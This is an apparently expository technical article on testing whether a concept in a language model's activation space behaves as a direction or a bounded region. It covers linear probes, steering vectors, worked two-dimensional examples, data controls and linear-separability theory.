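# Testing whether a concept in a language model's activation space is a direction or a region

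## What it means for a concept to be a direction or a region

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a long list of numbers called the activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called activation space. Researchers ask where in that space a concept lies. The concept might be that the text is in French, that the reviewer disliked the film, or that the day is Monday.

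A concept is a direction if moving an activation further along a certain vector adds more of the concept, wherever the activation started. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to sliders that the model adjusts for each input. A concept is a region if it is present only while the activation lies inside some bounded part of the space, so moving the activation too far removes the concept. The difference matters in practice because a common way to change a model's behaviour is to add a fixed vector to its activations, which is a sound method only if the concept is at least approximately a direction.

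### Probes, mean differences and steering

A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept in an activation *h*. It computes *w*·*h*, a sum of the activation's coordinates weighted by *w*, and returns yes when the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. Researchers fit *w* and *t* to labelled examples. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) mentions a typical case, in which the log-odds that the output language is French are a linear function of the activation.

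The difference-of-means vector is the mean activation of examples with the concept minus the mean activation of examples without it, so it needs no fitting. The examples are often contrasting prompts, such as truthful and untruthful ones. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes differences of this kind as the most widely used source of steering vectors. Additive steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The later layers then process the altered activation as usual.

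### The two definitions

Write *s*(*h*) for the strength of a concept at activation *h*. The concept is direction-defined if there is a vector *v* and a function *g* that never decreases, such that

*s*(*h*) = *g*(*v*·*h*) for every *h*.

The product *v*·*h* measures how far *h* lies along *v*, up to a constant factor. The definition therefore requires that strength depend only on that distance and never fall as the distance grows. Strength may level off, or it may jump from zero to its full value at a threshold.

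The concept is region-defined if there is a bounded set *R* such that the concept is present at *h* exactly when *h* belongs to *R*. Bounded means *R* fits inside some ball of finite radius. *R* may be a single piece or several separate pieces.

A region differs from a direction mainly in being bounded. A direction with a threshold also marks off part of the space, all the points on one side of a flat boundary, but this half-space is unbounded, and no amount of steering along *v* will leave it. Some sets satisfy neither definition. If a concept were present only between two parallel flat boundaries, its strength would depend only on the distance along *v*, but it would vanish once that distance became too great.

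### An example in two dimensions

The two definitions can differ even in two dimensions. Suppose the examples without the concept lie at (0, *y*), with *y* spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the examples with the concept fill a disc of radius 1 around (3, 0). The means are (0, 0) and (3, 0), so the difference-of-means vector is (3, 0). A probe with its threshold halfway between the means returns yes when the first coordinate exceeds 1.5, and it classifies every example correctly. It would do so even if the concept were region-defined, with the disc as its region *R*.

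| Starting point | Steering strength α | Steered point | Probe | Inside the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | (1.8, 0) | yes | no |
| (0, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) | 2 | (6, 0) | yes | no |
| (0, 0.6) | 1 | (3, 0.6) | yes | yes |
| (0, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) | yes | no |

The probe returns yes in all five rows, but in three of them the point is outside the disc. In the last row, steering (0, 2) by the full difference of means gives (3, 2), which has the same first coordinate as a typical positive example but is far from one.

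The two hypotheses make different predictions about steering further along *v*. If the concept is direction-defined, a larger α either strengthens the concept or leaves it unchanged. If it is region-defined, every straight path eventually leaves *R*. From (0, 0), the steered point is inside the disc only while α is between 2/3 and 4/3. More generally, if *R* fits in a ball of radius ρ around a centre *c*, the steered activation must be outside *R* once α times the length of *v* exceeds the distance from *h* to *c* plus ρ.

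The two definitions also differ in how they treat the other coordinates. Adding a vector at right angles to *v* does not change *v*·*h*, so it cannot affect a direction-defined concept. It can remove a region-defined one. In the example, adding (0, 2) to (3, 0) removes the concept without changing the probe's score.

Two activations equally far along *v* need the same α to reach a given strength of a concept defined by a direction. But the shift needed to reach the centre of a region depends on where the activation starts. It is (3, −2) from (0, 2) and (3, 1) from (0, −1). No multiple of (3, 0) can move an activation with *y* above 1 or below −1 into the disc, so the landing rate, the share of steered activations that end up in the disc, depends on both the starting points and the vector.

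The probe weights in the example, (1, 0), happen to point the same way as the difference of means, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object, which respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we describe each point (*x*, *y*) by the pair (*x*, *x* + *y*) instead, the difference of means becomes (3, 3), while the weights that give every point its old score are still (1, 0). The two vectors are now 45 degrees apart, although only the description has changed. A more careful version of the direction hypothesis would therefore measure strength with a vector *w* and steer with any *v* for which *w*·*v* is positive. Yao and colleagues find a related imprecision in a study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse requests. The study added a difference-of-means vector to activations, where the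 vector's length matters, and also removed the component along it, where only its direction matters. It reported both results as evidence for one refusal direction.

### Where activations lie and how later layers respond

So far, *s* could describe either of two things. One is the distribution of natural activations, meaning where they lie when ordinary text contains the concept. The other is the readout, meaning what the later layers do with an activation, whether or not any ordinary text would produce it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say that the literature often conflates two claims of this sort. They distinguish representation formation, the step from text to activation, from representation use, the step from activation to output. Probes give evidence about formation, but testing use requires an intervention, such as steering.

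In the example, the shape of the data can differ from the way later layers read the concept. Suppose the positive examples stay in their disc, but the later layers compute the concept's strength from the first coordinate alone. The data then form a compact cluster, while the readout is linear. The point (3, 2) produces the same behaviour as (3, 0), and (6, 0) produces twice as much. Steering from (0, 2) works even though the steered activation never enters the disc. The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose the natural examples stretch along the first axis from 2 to 10, with the stronger cases further out, but the later layers respond only between 2 and 4. A plot of the data would then suggest a direction, but steering to 6 would do nothing.

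A good probe therefore doesn't settle whether a concept is a direction or a region. Lee and colleagues propose counting a feature as linearly formed if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance over a stated set of inputs. The original example, with the disc as *R*, passes that test with no error.

A region claim about the distribution can be trivially true, because any finite collection of activations fits inside some ball. The claim is informative only if it describes the collection's shape, for instance that positive examples span a narrow range in coordinates other than *v*. In the example, the second coordinate of the positive examples runs from −1 to 1, compared with −2 to 2 for the rest.

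The region hypothesis makes a substantive claim about the readout, and some evidence supports it. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its result. The experimenters moved in steps from one prompt's activation after the first layer to another's and measured how the output changed. They found that the space divides into regions within which small changes hardly affect the output. Randomly initialised models showed no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and with model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) adds that this robustness depends on the direction of the change.

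These flat stretches, or activation plateaus, do not prove that concepts are regions. A plateau shows only that the output stays the same under small moves, not that the concept disappears after large ones. A direction-defined concept whose *g* is a step function would also have plateaus, one on each side of the step.

### Cases between the two

Many concepts may fit neither definition neatly. A concept may occupy several clusters. If there were a second disc of positive examples around (−3, 0), with as many examples as the one around (3, 0), the mean of the positives would be (0, 0). The difference of means would then be the zero vector, and additive steering would change nothing. A concept may also need more than one number, as a place on Earth needs a latitude and a longitude. It then corresponds to a subspace of several dimensions in which every position has a meaning. Or the natural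 examples may lie along a curve, and points off the curve, even those midway between two examples, may have no particular meaning.

The best-known curved case comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls a feature with several dimensions reducible, or a bundle of simpler ones, if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or, roughly, never active together. Latitude and longitude would be independent, while different dog breeds would never be active together. A circle can't be split either way, because a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position without determining it.

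They looked for irreducible features using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score of irreducibility. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such circles from a symmetry in how often words occur near one another.

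Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, about chance, even though it has the circles, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model uses it. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this had nearly the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation. They also placed activations at points across the plane, from the centre to twice the circle's radius, and found that the angle determined the answer.

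In this plane, Monday seems to be a wedge. Moving outwards from the centre keeps the day the same, as the direction hypothesis predicts, but moving around the centre changes it. A readout that gave each day a linear score and picked the highest would also divide the plane into wedges, so the result cannot rule out linear scoring. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

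In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekday circle, studying natural activations separately from the readout. They collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this shift, the scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters with few activations between them.

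The readout was uneven as well. Steering around the circle at layer 2 changed the behaviour little near each day and rapidly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the same kind of steering changed it much more smoothly. The same circle can therefore look discrete or continuous depending on how many layers are left to process it, so anyone describing a readout has to specify the layer. Gupta and colleagues also point out that one would most expect clusters in a concept with only seven values, so their result may not carry over to something like colour.

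### Where the two views came from, and what they imply for steering

The idea that concepts are directions is older than transformers. In word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage and colleagues stated in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 5 papers that used the phrase by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025.

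Researchers have meant different things by the claim that concepts are directions. In 2024 Smith separated a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Circular features are evidence against the strong form. Lee and colleagues observe that the weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Park and colleagues distinguished three claims: that the differences between paired examples share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They showed that the three claims agree under a suitable definition of angle, but their proof covers only the last layer, whereas probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers.

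Results also depend on how researchers describe the feature. Probes on a model of the board game Othello reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99 per cent when they were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must specify its model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims about regions.

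The polytope account gave the region view a mechanistic form in 2022. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Each of these neurons splits the space along a flat boundary, and is on at one side and off at the other. Together, the neurons divide the space into a huge number of flat-sided cells, or polytopes. Inside each cell, the network computes a single linear map plus a constant, so a direction can have a fixed effect within a cell and a different one elsewhere. Neighbouring cells differ by the state of one neuron and usually compute much the same thing. On this account, a concept is therefore most naturally identified with a group of neighbouring cells that share one meaning, called a monosemantic region.

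The cells are too fine to be concepts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that a straight path between two prompts typically crosses one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off. The design of transformers also favours directions from the origin over bounded cells. Each layer rescales its input activation to a roughly constant length, so it responds in nearly the same way to *h* and to 2*h*. This counts against regions that differ only in distance from the origin, but a concept could still occupy a limited patch of the sphere of rescaled activations, with an edge that steering can overshoot or miss.

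The two views lead to different ways of steering a model. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths between weekdays with paths along a fitted curve, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, probability passed from each day to the next in order. Along the straight path, which cut through the inside of the circle of weekdays, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activation space as a mixture of Gaussian regions. They steer towards the centre of a region, *μ*, instead of along a vector, by replacing the activation *h* with (1 − α)*h* + α*μ*.

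In the two-dimensional example, this moves (0, 2) into the disc once α exceeds about 0.72, and at α = 1 it moves every starting point to (3, 0). That erases the second coordinate and any other information the activation held. Additive steering would have kept the second coordinate at 2, which helps if the readout is linear but causes the steering to fail otherwise.

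## Choosing the activations, labels and controls

Every test of whether a concept is a direction or a region starts from a set of labelled activations. Suppose the concept is a reviewer's dislike of a film, and the data are reviews rated from one to five stars. A researcher first has to decide which activations to collect, which reviews to label as examples of the concept, how to scale the coordinates and what to compare the result with.

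### Layer and token position

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 20 concepts in three models and found that the best layer varied by concept. To narrow the search, they measured how closely the activation differences between contrasting prompts agreed in direction at each layer. Steering tended to work where agreement was high. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials, instead of 13.7, to come within 5 per cent of the best result.

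The shortcut sometimes fails. For a concept labelled "Golden Gate centric" in Gemma 2 2B, agreement peaked in early layers while steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, and the restriction lowered the score by 9 points out of 100. Trying every layer is also risky. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared eight distance measures at each of 63 layers, and some of those 504 combinations may separate the groups well by luck. It is safest to choose the layer using one part of the data, then keep it fixed for all the tests. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* leaves out the last layer because it behaves atypically.

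Researchers usually take activations from the last token of the prompt or average them over the tokens of the response. Robertson and colleagues steered with response averages, which worked better, but used the last prompt token to choose layers. In 21 of their 60 combinations of model and concept, the layers with high agreement at the last prompt token had little relation to those for the response average (a correlation below 0.2), so a result from one may not hold for the other.

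Averaging activations over tokens can also hide the shape of a region. If the activations of individual tokens lie on a ring, their average falls near the centre, where no token's activation lies. Using only the last prompt token avoids this problem, but which token comes last depends on the model. Chat models wrap the user's text in extra marker tokens, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position to read.

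A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing which token positions the vector was added to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 80 in a LLaMA model when adding the vector only to the last prompt token, but no more than 3 when adding it to every token.

### Labels

Labels can come from the dataset or from the model's own answers. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used the model's answers because they wanted to know which arguments the model treats as valid. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B classified only 61 per cent of valid arguments with implausible conclusions as valid. Dataset labels would have put the other 39 per cent among the valid examples, although the model had classified them as invalid.

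Dataset labels suit questions about the distribution, such as where activations lie when a review is hostile. Model labels suit questions about the readout, but they can determine a test's result in advance. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a final linear layer assigns each activation to the class with the highest score, the classes always form convex sets at that layer. Any two such classes are also linearly separable. Finding either property at the last layer is therefore not evidence about the concept if the labels come from the model's predictions.

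Testing for a steady increase requires graded labels. The labels "liked" and "disliked" give only two average positions along the direction, which can't show whether the increase between them is steady. Star ratings give five averages, which might rise as the rating drops from five stars to two, then fall at one star. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility comes in degrees but reduce it to true or false to make it comparable with validity. That was reasonable for their purpose, but true-or-false labels can't show whether plausibility grows steadily along their vector. The grades must also come from a source other than the probe, since the probe's score rises along its direction by definition.

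### Matched pairs and three portions of data

A matched pair is two texts that differ only in the concept, for example the same review with "gripping" changed to "dull". Without such pairs, the difference of means also reflects differences in length, topic and style. Bertolazzi and colleagues balanced 1,280 arguments across all 64 forms of the syllogism, a type of argument with two premises, and across plausible and implausible conclusions. Their main finding was that the vectors for validity and plausibility were alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To check whether the shared yes-or-no format could explain this finding, they compared the validity vectors with those for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks. The average similarity there stayed between −0.17 and 0.13.

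Pairs that share a topic are not independent. Robertson and colleagues applied five pairs of contrasting instructions to each of 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per concept. On average, the question accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the direction of these differences, the instruction pair for 16 per cent, and the combination of the two for the rest. Researchers should therefore divide the data by question, so that no question appears in more than one portion.

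The experiment needs three separate sets of questions, one to choose the layer and fit the direction, one to calibrate the region's boundary, and one to run the test. Splitting 100 questions into sets of 40, 30 and 30 would give 200, 150 and 150 pairs. Calibration needs its own set because a centre fitted to some examples lies closer to them than to new ones, so a boundary drawn around the fitting examples would exclude too many new ones.

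A few unusually long differences can also distort the mean. In Gemma 3 27B, some of the Golden Gate differences were about ten times as long as the rest, and scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging improved steering by 6.5 points. But the length of the rescaled average no longer measures the distance between the two classes, so anyone testing whether steering at α = 1 reaches the target region has to restore that length first.

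### What a change of coordinates does to the results

An affine map replaces each activation *h* with *Ah* + *b*, where *A* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed shift. It is invertible if another map undoes it. Rotations, shifts and separate rescalings of each coordinate are examples of invertible affine maps. Some measurements give the same result after any such map, while others depend on the scale of each coordinate.

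Mahalanobis distance is one of the more robust measurements. It compares an activation's distance from a centre *μ* with the spread of the data in that direction. It equals √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)), where the covariance matrix *Σ* describes how much the coordinates vary, separately and together. An invertible affine map *h* → *Ah* + *b* changes *h* − *μ* to *A*(*h* − *μ*) and *Σ* to *AΣA*ᵀ, so the *A*s cancel and the distance stays the same.

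| Measurement | Unchanged by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | any invertible affine map | new probe weights make up for the map |
| Euclidean convexity | any invertible affine map | straight segments stay straight |
| Mahalanobis distance | any invertible affine map | the covariance changes with the points |
| K-means clusters | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | depend on ordinary distances |
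| Nearest neighbours | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | depend on the order of distances |
| Nearest-neighbour graphs | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | link each point to its nearest neighbours |
| Cosine similarity of activations | rotation, uniform scaling | depends on where the origin is |

Two common numerical fixes weaken the guarantees in the first three rows. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, *Σ* has no inverse, so researchers often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. The *A*s then no longer cancel exactly. A penalty on large probe weights makes the fitted probe depend on the scale of the coordinates, although rescaling them doesn't change whether the data are separable.

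K-means assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with positives in a disc around (3, 0) and negatives on a line through the origin, the best split into two clusters separates the positives from the negatives. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, the best split instead separates points with positive *y* from points with negative *y*, although a linear probe still classifies every point correctly.

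Real activations contain coordinates that have this effect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four extreme values among about 40,000 in LLaMA2-7B, often several orders of magnitude above the median. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. K-means on unscaled activations would mostly cluster them by those directions, whatever the concept.

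Moving to a later layer may not avoid massive activations, because *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that they typically arise early and persist through the residual stream. Leaving out the first token is an easy precaution. In an example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found massive values only at the first token.

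Coordinates that dominate distances between activations may matter little to the readout. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four older models, including GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero, and without it, almost entirely different pairs of tokens counted as similar. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

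Centring subtracts the mean activation. It changes cosine similarities but leaves all distances unchanged, so it has no effect on k-means or nearest neighbours based on distance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot. Centring and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked more consistently.

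Whitening goes further by rescaling the data so that the spread is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Euclidean distance between the whitened points then equals Mahalanobis distance between the original points. Whitening stops large coordinates from dominating, but it can also hide real clusters. Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that equal spread in all directions is incompatible with well-defined clusters. When they optimised word and sentence embeddings for classification, the embeddings became better clustered and less evenly spread. The correlations between the measures of clustering and even spread ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

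The conflict is worse in high dimensions. Suppose two equally large classes differ along one axis of a 4,096-dimensional space. After whitening, the average squared distance between two points is at least 8,190 if they share a class and at most 8,194 if they don't. K-means would have difficulty separating the classes with so small a difference, though a linear probe could separate them along that axis. In two dimensions, these figures are 2 and 6, and the clusters would be easy to see. Whitening by the spread within each class, instead of the overall spread, preserves the gap but uses the labels, so the researcher should estimate that spread from the fitting portion alone. Since no scaling is neutral, distance-based tests are best run on raw, standardised and whitened activations. If clusters appear under only one of these, the researcher needs an independent reason to prefer that scaling.

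### Shuffled labels, random vectors and natural examples

Shuffling the labels shows how well a test scores when there is no concept to find. Hewitt and Liang introduced a version of this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe on those labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used shuffled labels on a task with two equally common answers. Probes trained on them averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent accuracy over ten shuffles, while probes trained on the real labels exceeded 99.9 per cent.

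The shuffle should preserve everything except the labels' link to the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the text, if success is more common at some positions. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored 0.28 higher than the controls on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For matched pairs, the equivalent is to swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, which keeps topic and length balanced.

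Randomising the labels also works as a control for other tests. For graded labels, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the numerical targets ten times and reports 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control error. Tětková and colleagues found that random labels reduce their graph convexity score to about one divided by the number of classes, or 25 per cent with four classes. A high control score is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the activations and not only on how much the probe can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one.

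For steering, the basic control is a random vector of the same length as the concept vector. If the random vector changes the output just as much, the concept vector has no special role. But a vector drawn evenly from all directions is a weak control because, as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out, real activations spread unevenly across directions, and this alone may explain some differences in sensitivity. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses a fairer control, the difference between two randomly paired natural activations, which matches the concept vector in everything but meaning.

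*SteerCheck* (2026) also considers vectors made by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, and warns that these can remain aligned with the real vector. Using more pairs does not fix this. If the differences have mean *m* and typically lie a distance *s* from it, the average's component along *m* and the remaining noise shrink at the same rate as pairs are added. The typical cosine similarity with *m* therefore stays at roughly |*m*|/√(|*m*|² + *s*²). If *s* is twice the length of *m*, that is about 0.45. Researchers should measure this similarity before treating such a vector as a null case.

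The highest landing rate to expect from steering is the share of held-out natural positives that fall inside the calibrated region. If that share is 94 per cent, a landing rate of 90 per cent for steered activations is nearly as good as possible. The share of unsteered negatives inside the region gives the baseline. If it is already 60 per cent, the region is too loose for a useful test.

### Planted concepts

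The controls so far show what happens when there is no concept. To measure how often a test mistakes a region for a direction, or the reverse, a researcher needs concepts whose shape is known in advance. Tětková and colleagues use synthetic points for this, and show that a convex set can get a poor graph score if its points fall into isolated groups. A researcher can make the noise more realistic by planting a concept of known shape in real activations of unrelated text, taken at the chosen layer and position. Artificial Gaussian noise would lack the correlations and extreme coordinates that cause problems for these tests.

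To plant a direction-defined concept, an experimenter can pick a vector *u* of length 1, such as a rescaled difference between two random activations. For each activation *h*, the experimenter draws a grade *z* and replaces *h* with *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *zu*. This sets the component along *u* to *z* and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* unchanged. The concept's strength is then *z*, and an example is positive if *z* exceeds a threshold.

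An experimenter can plant a region-defined concept by choosing ten perpendicular unit vectors and a ball in the subspace they span. For positive examples, the experimenter replaces the activation's component in that subspace with a random point in the ball. For negative examples, the experimenter keeps the natural component but discards any example whose component falls inside the ball. The concept is present only if the component lies in the ball and the rest of the activation is no longer than the corresponding part of any natural activation gets. The second condition keeps the region bounded.

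The two planted concepts should both match the real concept in number of examples and in distance between class means. Otherwise a test might tell the planted concepts apart by how strong they are. The negatives should also vary in position. If they all lie on one side of the ball, a linear probe may classify every example correctly, as in the disc example. If some also lie on the far side, the natural data alone can show that the concept ends.

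The researcher then generates, say, 200 datasets of each kind and runs the whole procedure on each, including the choice of scaling and the calibration. If a test classifies 10 of the 200 planted directions as regions, its false-region rate is 5 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If it also classifies 80 of the 200 planted regions as directions, a result of "direction" on the real concept is weak evidence.

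These error rates apply to tests of the distribution. They also apply to the calculations in steering tests when the planted strength is used in place of the model's behaviour. They do not cover the model's readout of the concept, because the later layers never learned to respond to a planted concept.

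## What linear separability shows and does not show

Two sets of activations are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate them completely. If a concept is a direction with a sharp threshold, the activations with the concept are always linearly separable from those without it. This is also true of many concepts that are regions, so a successful linear probe is weaker evidence for a direction than it may seem.

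### Fitting and scoring a probe

Linear probes are usually fitted by logistic regression, which sets the log-odds of the concept at activation *h* to *w*·*h* − *t*. The probe returns yes when the odds are better than even. Fitting chooses the *w* and *t* that maximise the log-likelihood (the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) minus a penalty on the length of *w*. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit when the fitting examples are separable, because doubling a separating *w* and *t* always raises the likelihood.

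A probe's score is meaningful only on examples left out of the fit. Accuracy is the share of those examples the probe classifies correctly, while held-out log-likelihood also takes its confidence into account. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that a reviewer disliked a film. If the reviewer did dislike it, a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a probability of 0.6 scores −0.51, although both count as correct for accuracy. Either score needs a baseline, such as the result for shuffled labels, because a probe that always outputs "no" is 90 per cent accurate when "no" is the correct answer for 90 per cent of the examples.

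### Random labels are separable too

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat boundary can split a set of points into two classes. He assumed that the points are in general position, which for a small set means that no point lies in the flat subspace through the others. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate every two-class labelling of up to 4,097 such points.

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can separate 2,000 points in general position, however they are labelled. It is enough to find *w* and *t* such that *w*·*h* − *t* equals 1 at every positive point and −1 at every negative one. That gives 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a threshold), which always have a solution for such points. If a researcher labelled 2,000 reviews by tossing a coin, a probe could still fit every label. It would be right about half the time on new reviews labelled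 the same way, so only held-out accuracy counts as evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

The share of labellings that are separable falls sharply as points are added. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives about 98 per cent at 8,000 points, half at 8,194 and about 1 per cent at 8,400. Real activations are often strongly correlated, so the drop comes at fewer points. If they lay exactly in a 300-dimensional subspace, separability would be guaranteed only up to 301 points.

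Cover's count weakens one result in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on why steering works for some behaviours and not others. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun fitted two kinds of linear classifier to 500 positive and 500 negative activations from Llama 2 7B Chat, then plotted the same activations along the fitted directions. The two groups hardly overlapped, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. But the activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a hyperplane could separate any 1,000 of them in general position, however they were labelled.

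### Two separate regions are separable

Perfect accuracy on held-out data would still not show that the concept is a direction, because a flat boundary can also separate two regions. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees this for any two convex sets that do not overlap and are compact, meaning that they are bounded and include their own edges.

To prove this, let *a* and *b* be the closest pair of points, with *a* in the first set and *b* in the second, and draw the boundary through their midpoint at right angles to the line between them. If the first set had a point on the far side of this boundary, it would also contain the whole segment from *a* to that point, because the set is convex. The segment starts out towards *b*, so some point on it would be closer to *b* than *a* is, which contradicts the choice of *a* and *b* as the closest pair. The same argument applies to the second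 set.

If hostile reviews occupy one ball in activation space and friendly reviews occupy another, a linear probe can classify every new review correctly, even though both concepts are regions. A linear probe can likewise separate the disc from the line of negatives in the two-dimensional example, because both are convex.

A linear probe's failure is more informative than its success. If the positive examples fill a ball and the negatives surround it, any half-space that contains all the positives also contains some negatives. This cannot happen if the concept is defined by a sharp threshold along a direction. So a linear probe that fails on held-out data is evidence against a direction, provided the labels are accurate and there were enough examples to fit the probe.

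### Two Gaussian clusters

Real classes usually overlap, and then the question is how the odds of the concept change across the space. Suppose positive activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean *μ*₁ and negative ones a Gaussian with mean *μ*₀, both with the same covariance matrix *Σ*. If a share *p* of all examples is positive, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds at *h* as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ½(*h* − *μ*₁)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*₁) + ½(*h* − *μ*₀)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*₀).

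Multiplying out the brackets produces −½*h*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*h* from the first and +½*h*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*h* from the second. These cancel, and what remains is exactly linear:

log-odds = *w*·*h* − *t*, where *w* = *Σ*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

and *t* is a constant. So the positives form a compact cluster, yet the odds depend only on the distance along *w* and never fall as it grows. Labelled natural examples cannot show whether the concept is the cluster or the direction.

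An example with one coordinate shows why linear separability doesn't settle whether a concept is a direction or a region. If negatives and positives are equally common and normally distributed, with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds of a positive are 4*x* − 8. At *x* = 40 they reach 152, which is virtual certainty, even though 40 is 36 standard deviations from the mean of the positives. A rule that counts everything above 2 as positive and a rule that counts only values between 2 and 9 disagree on fewer than one natural example in a million, but they give opposite predictions for an activation that steering has pushed to 12.

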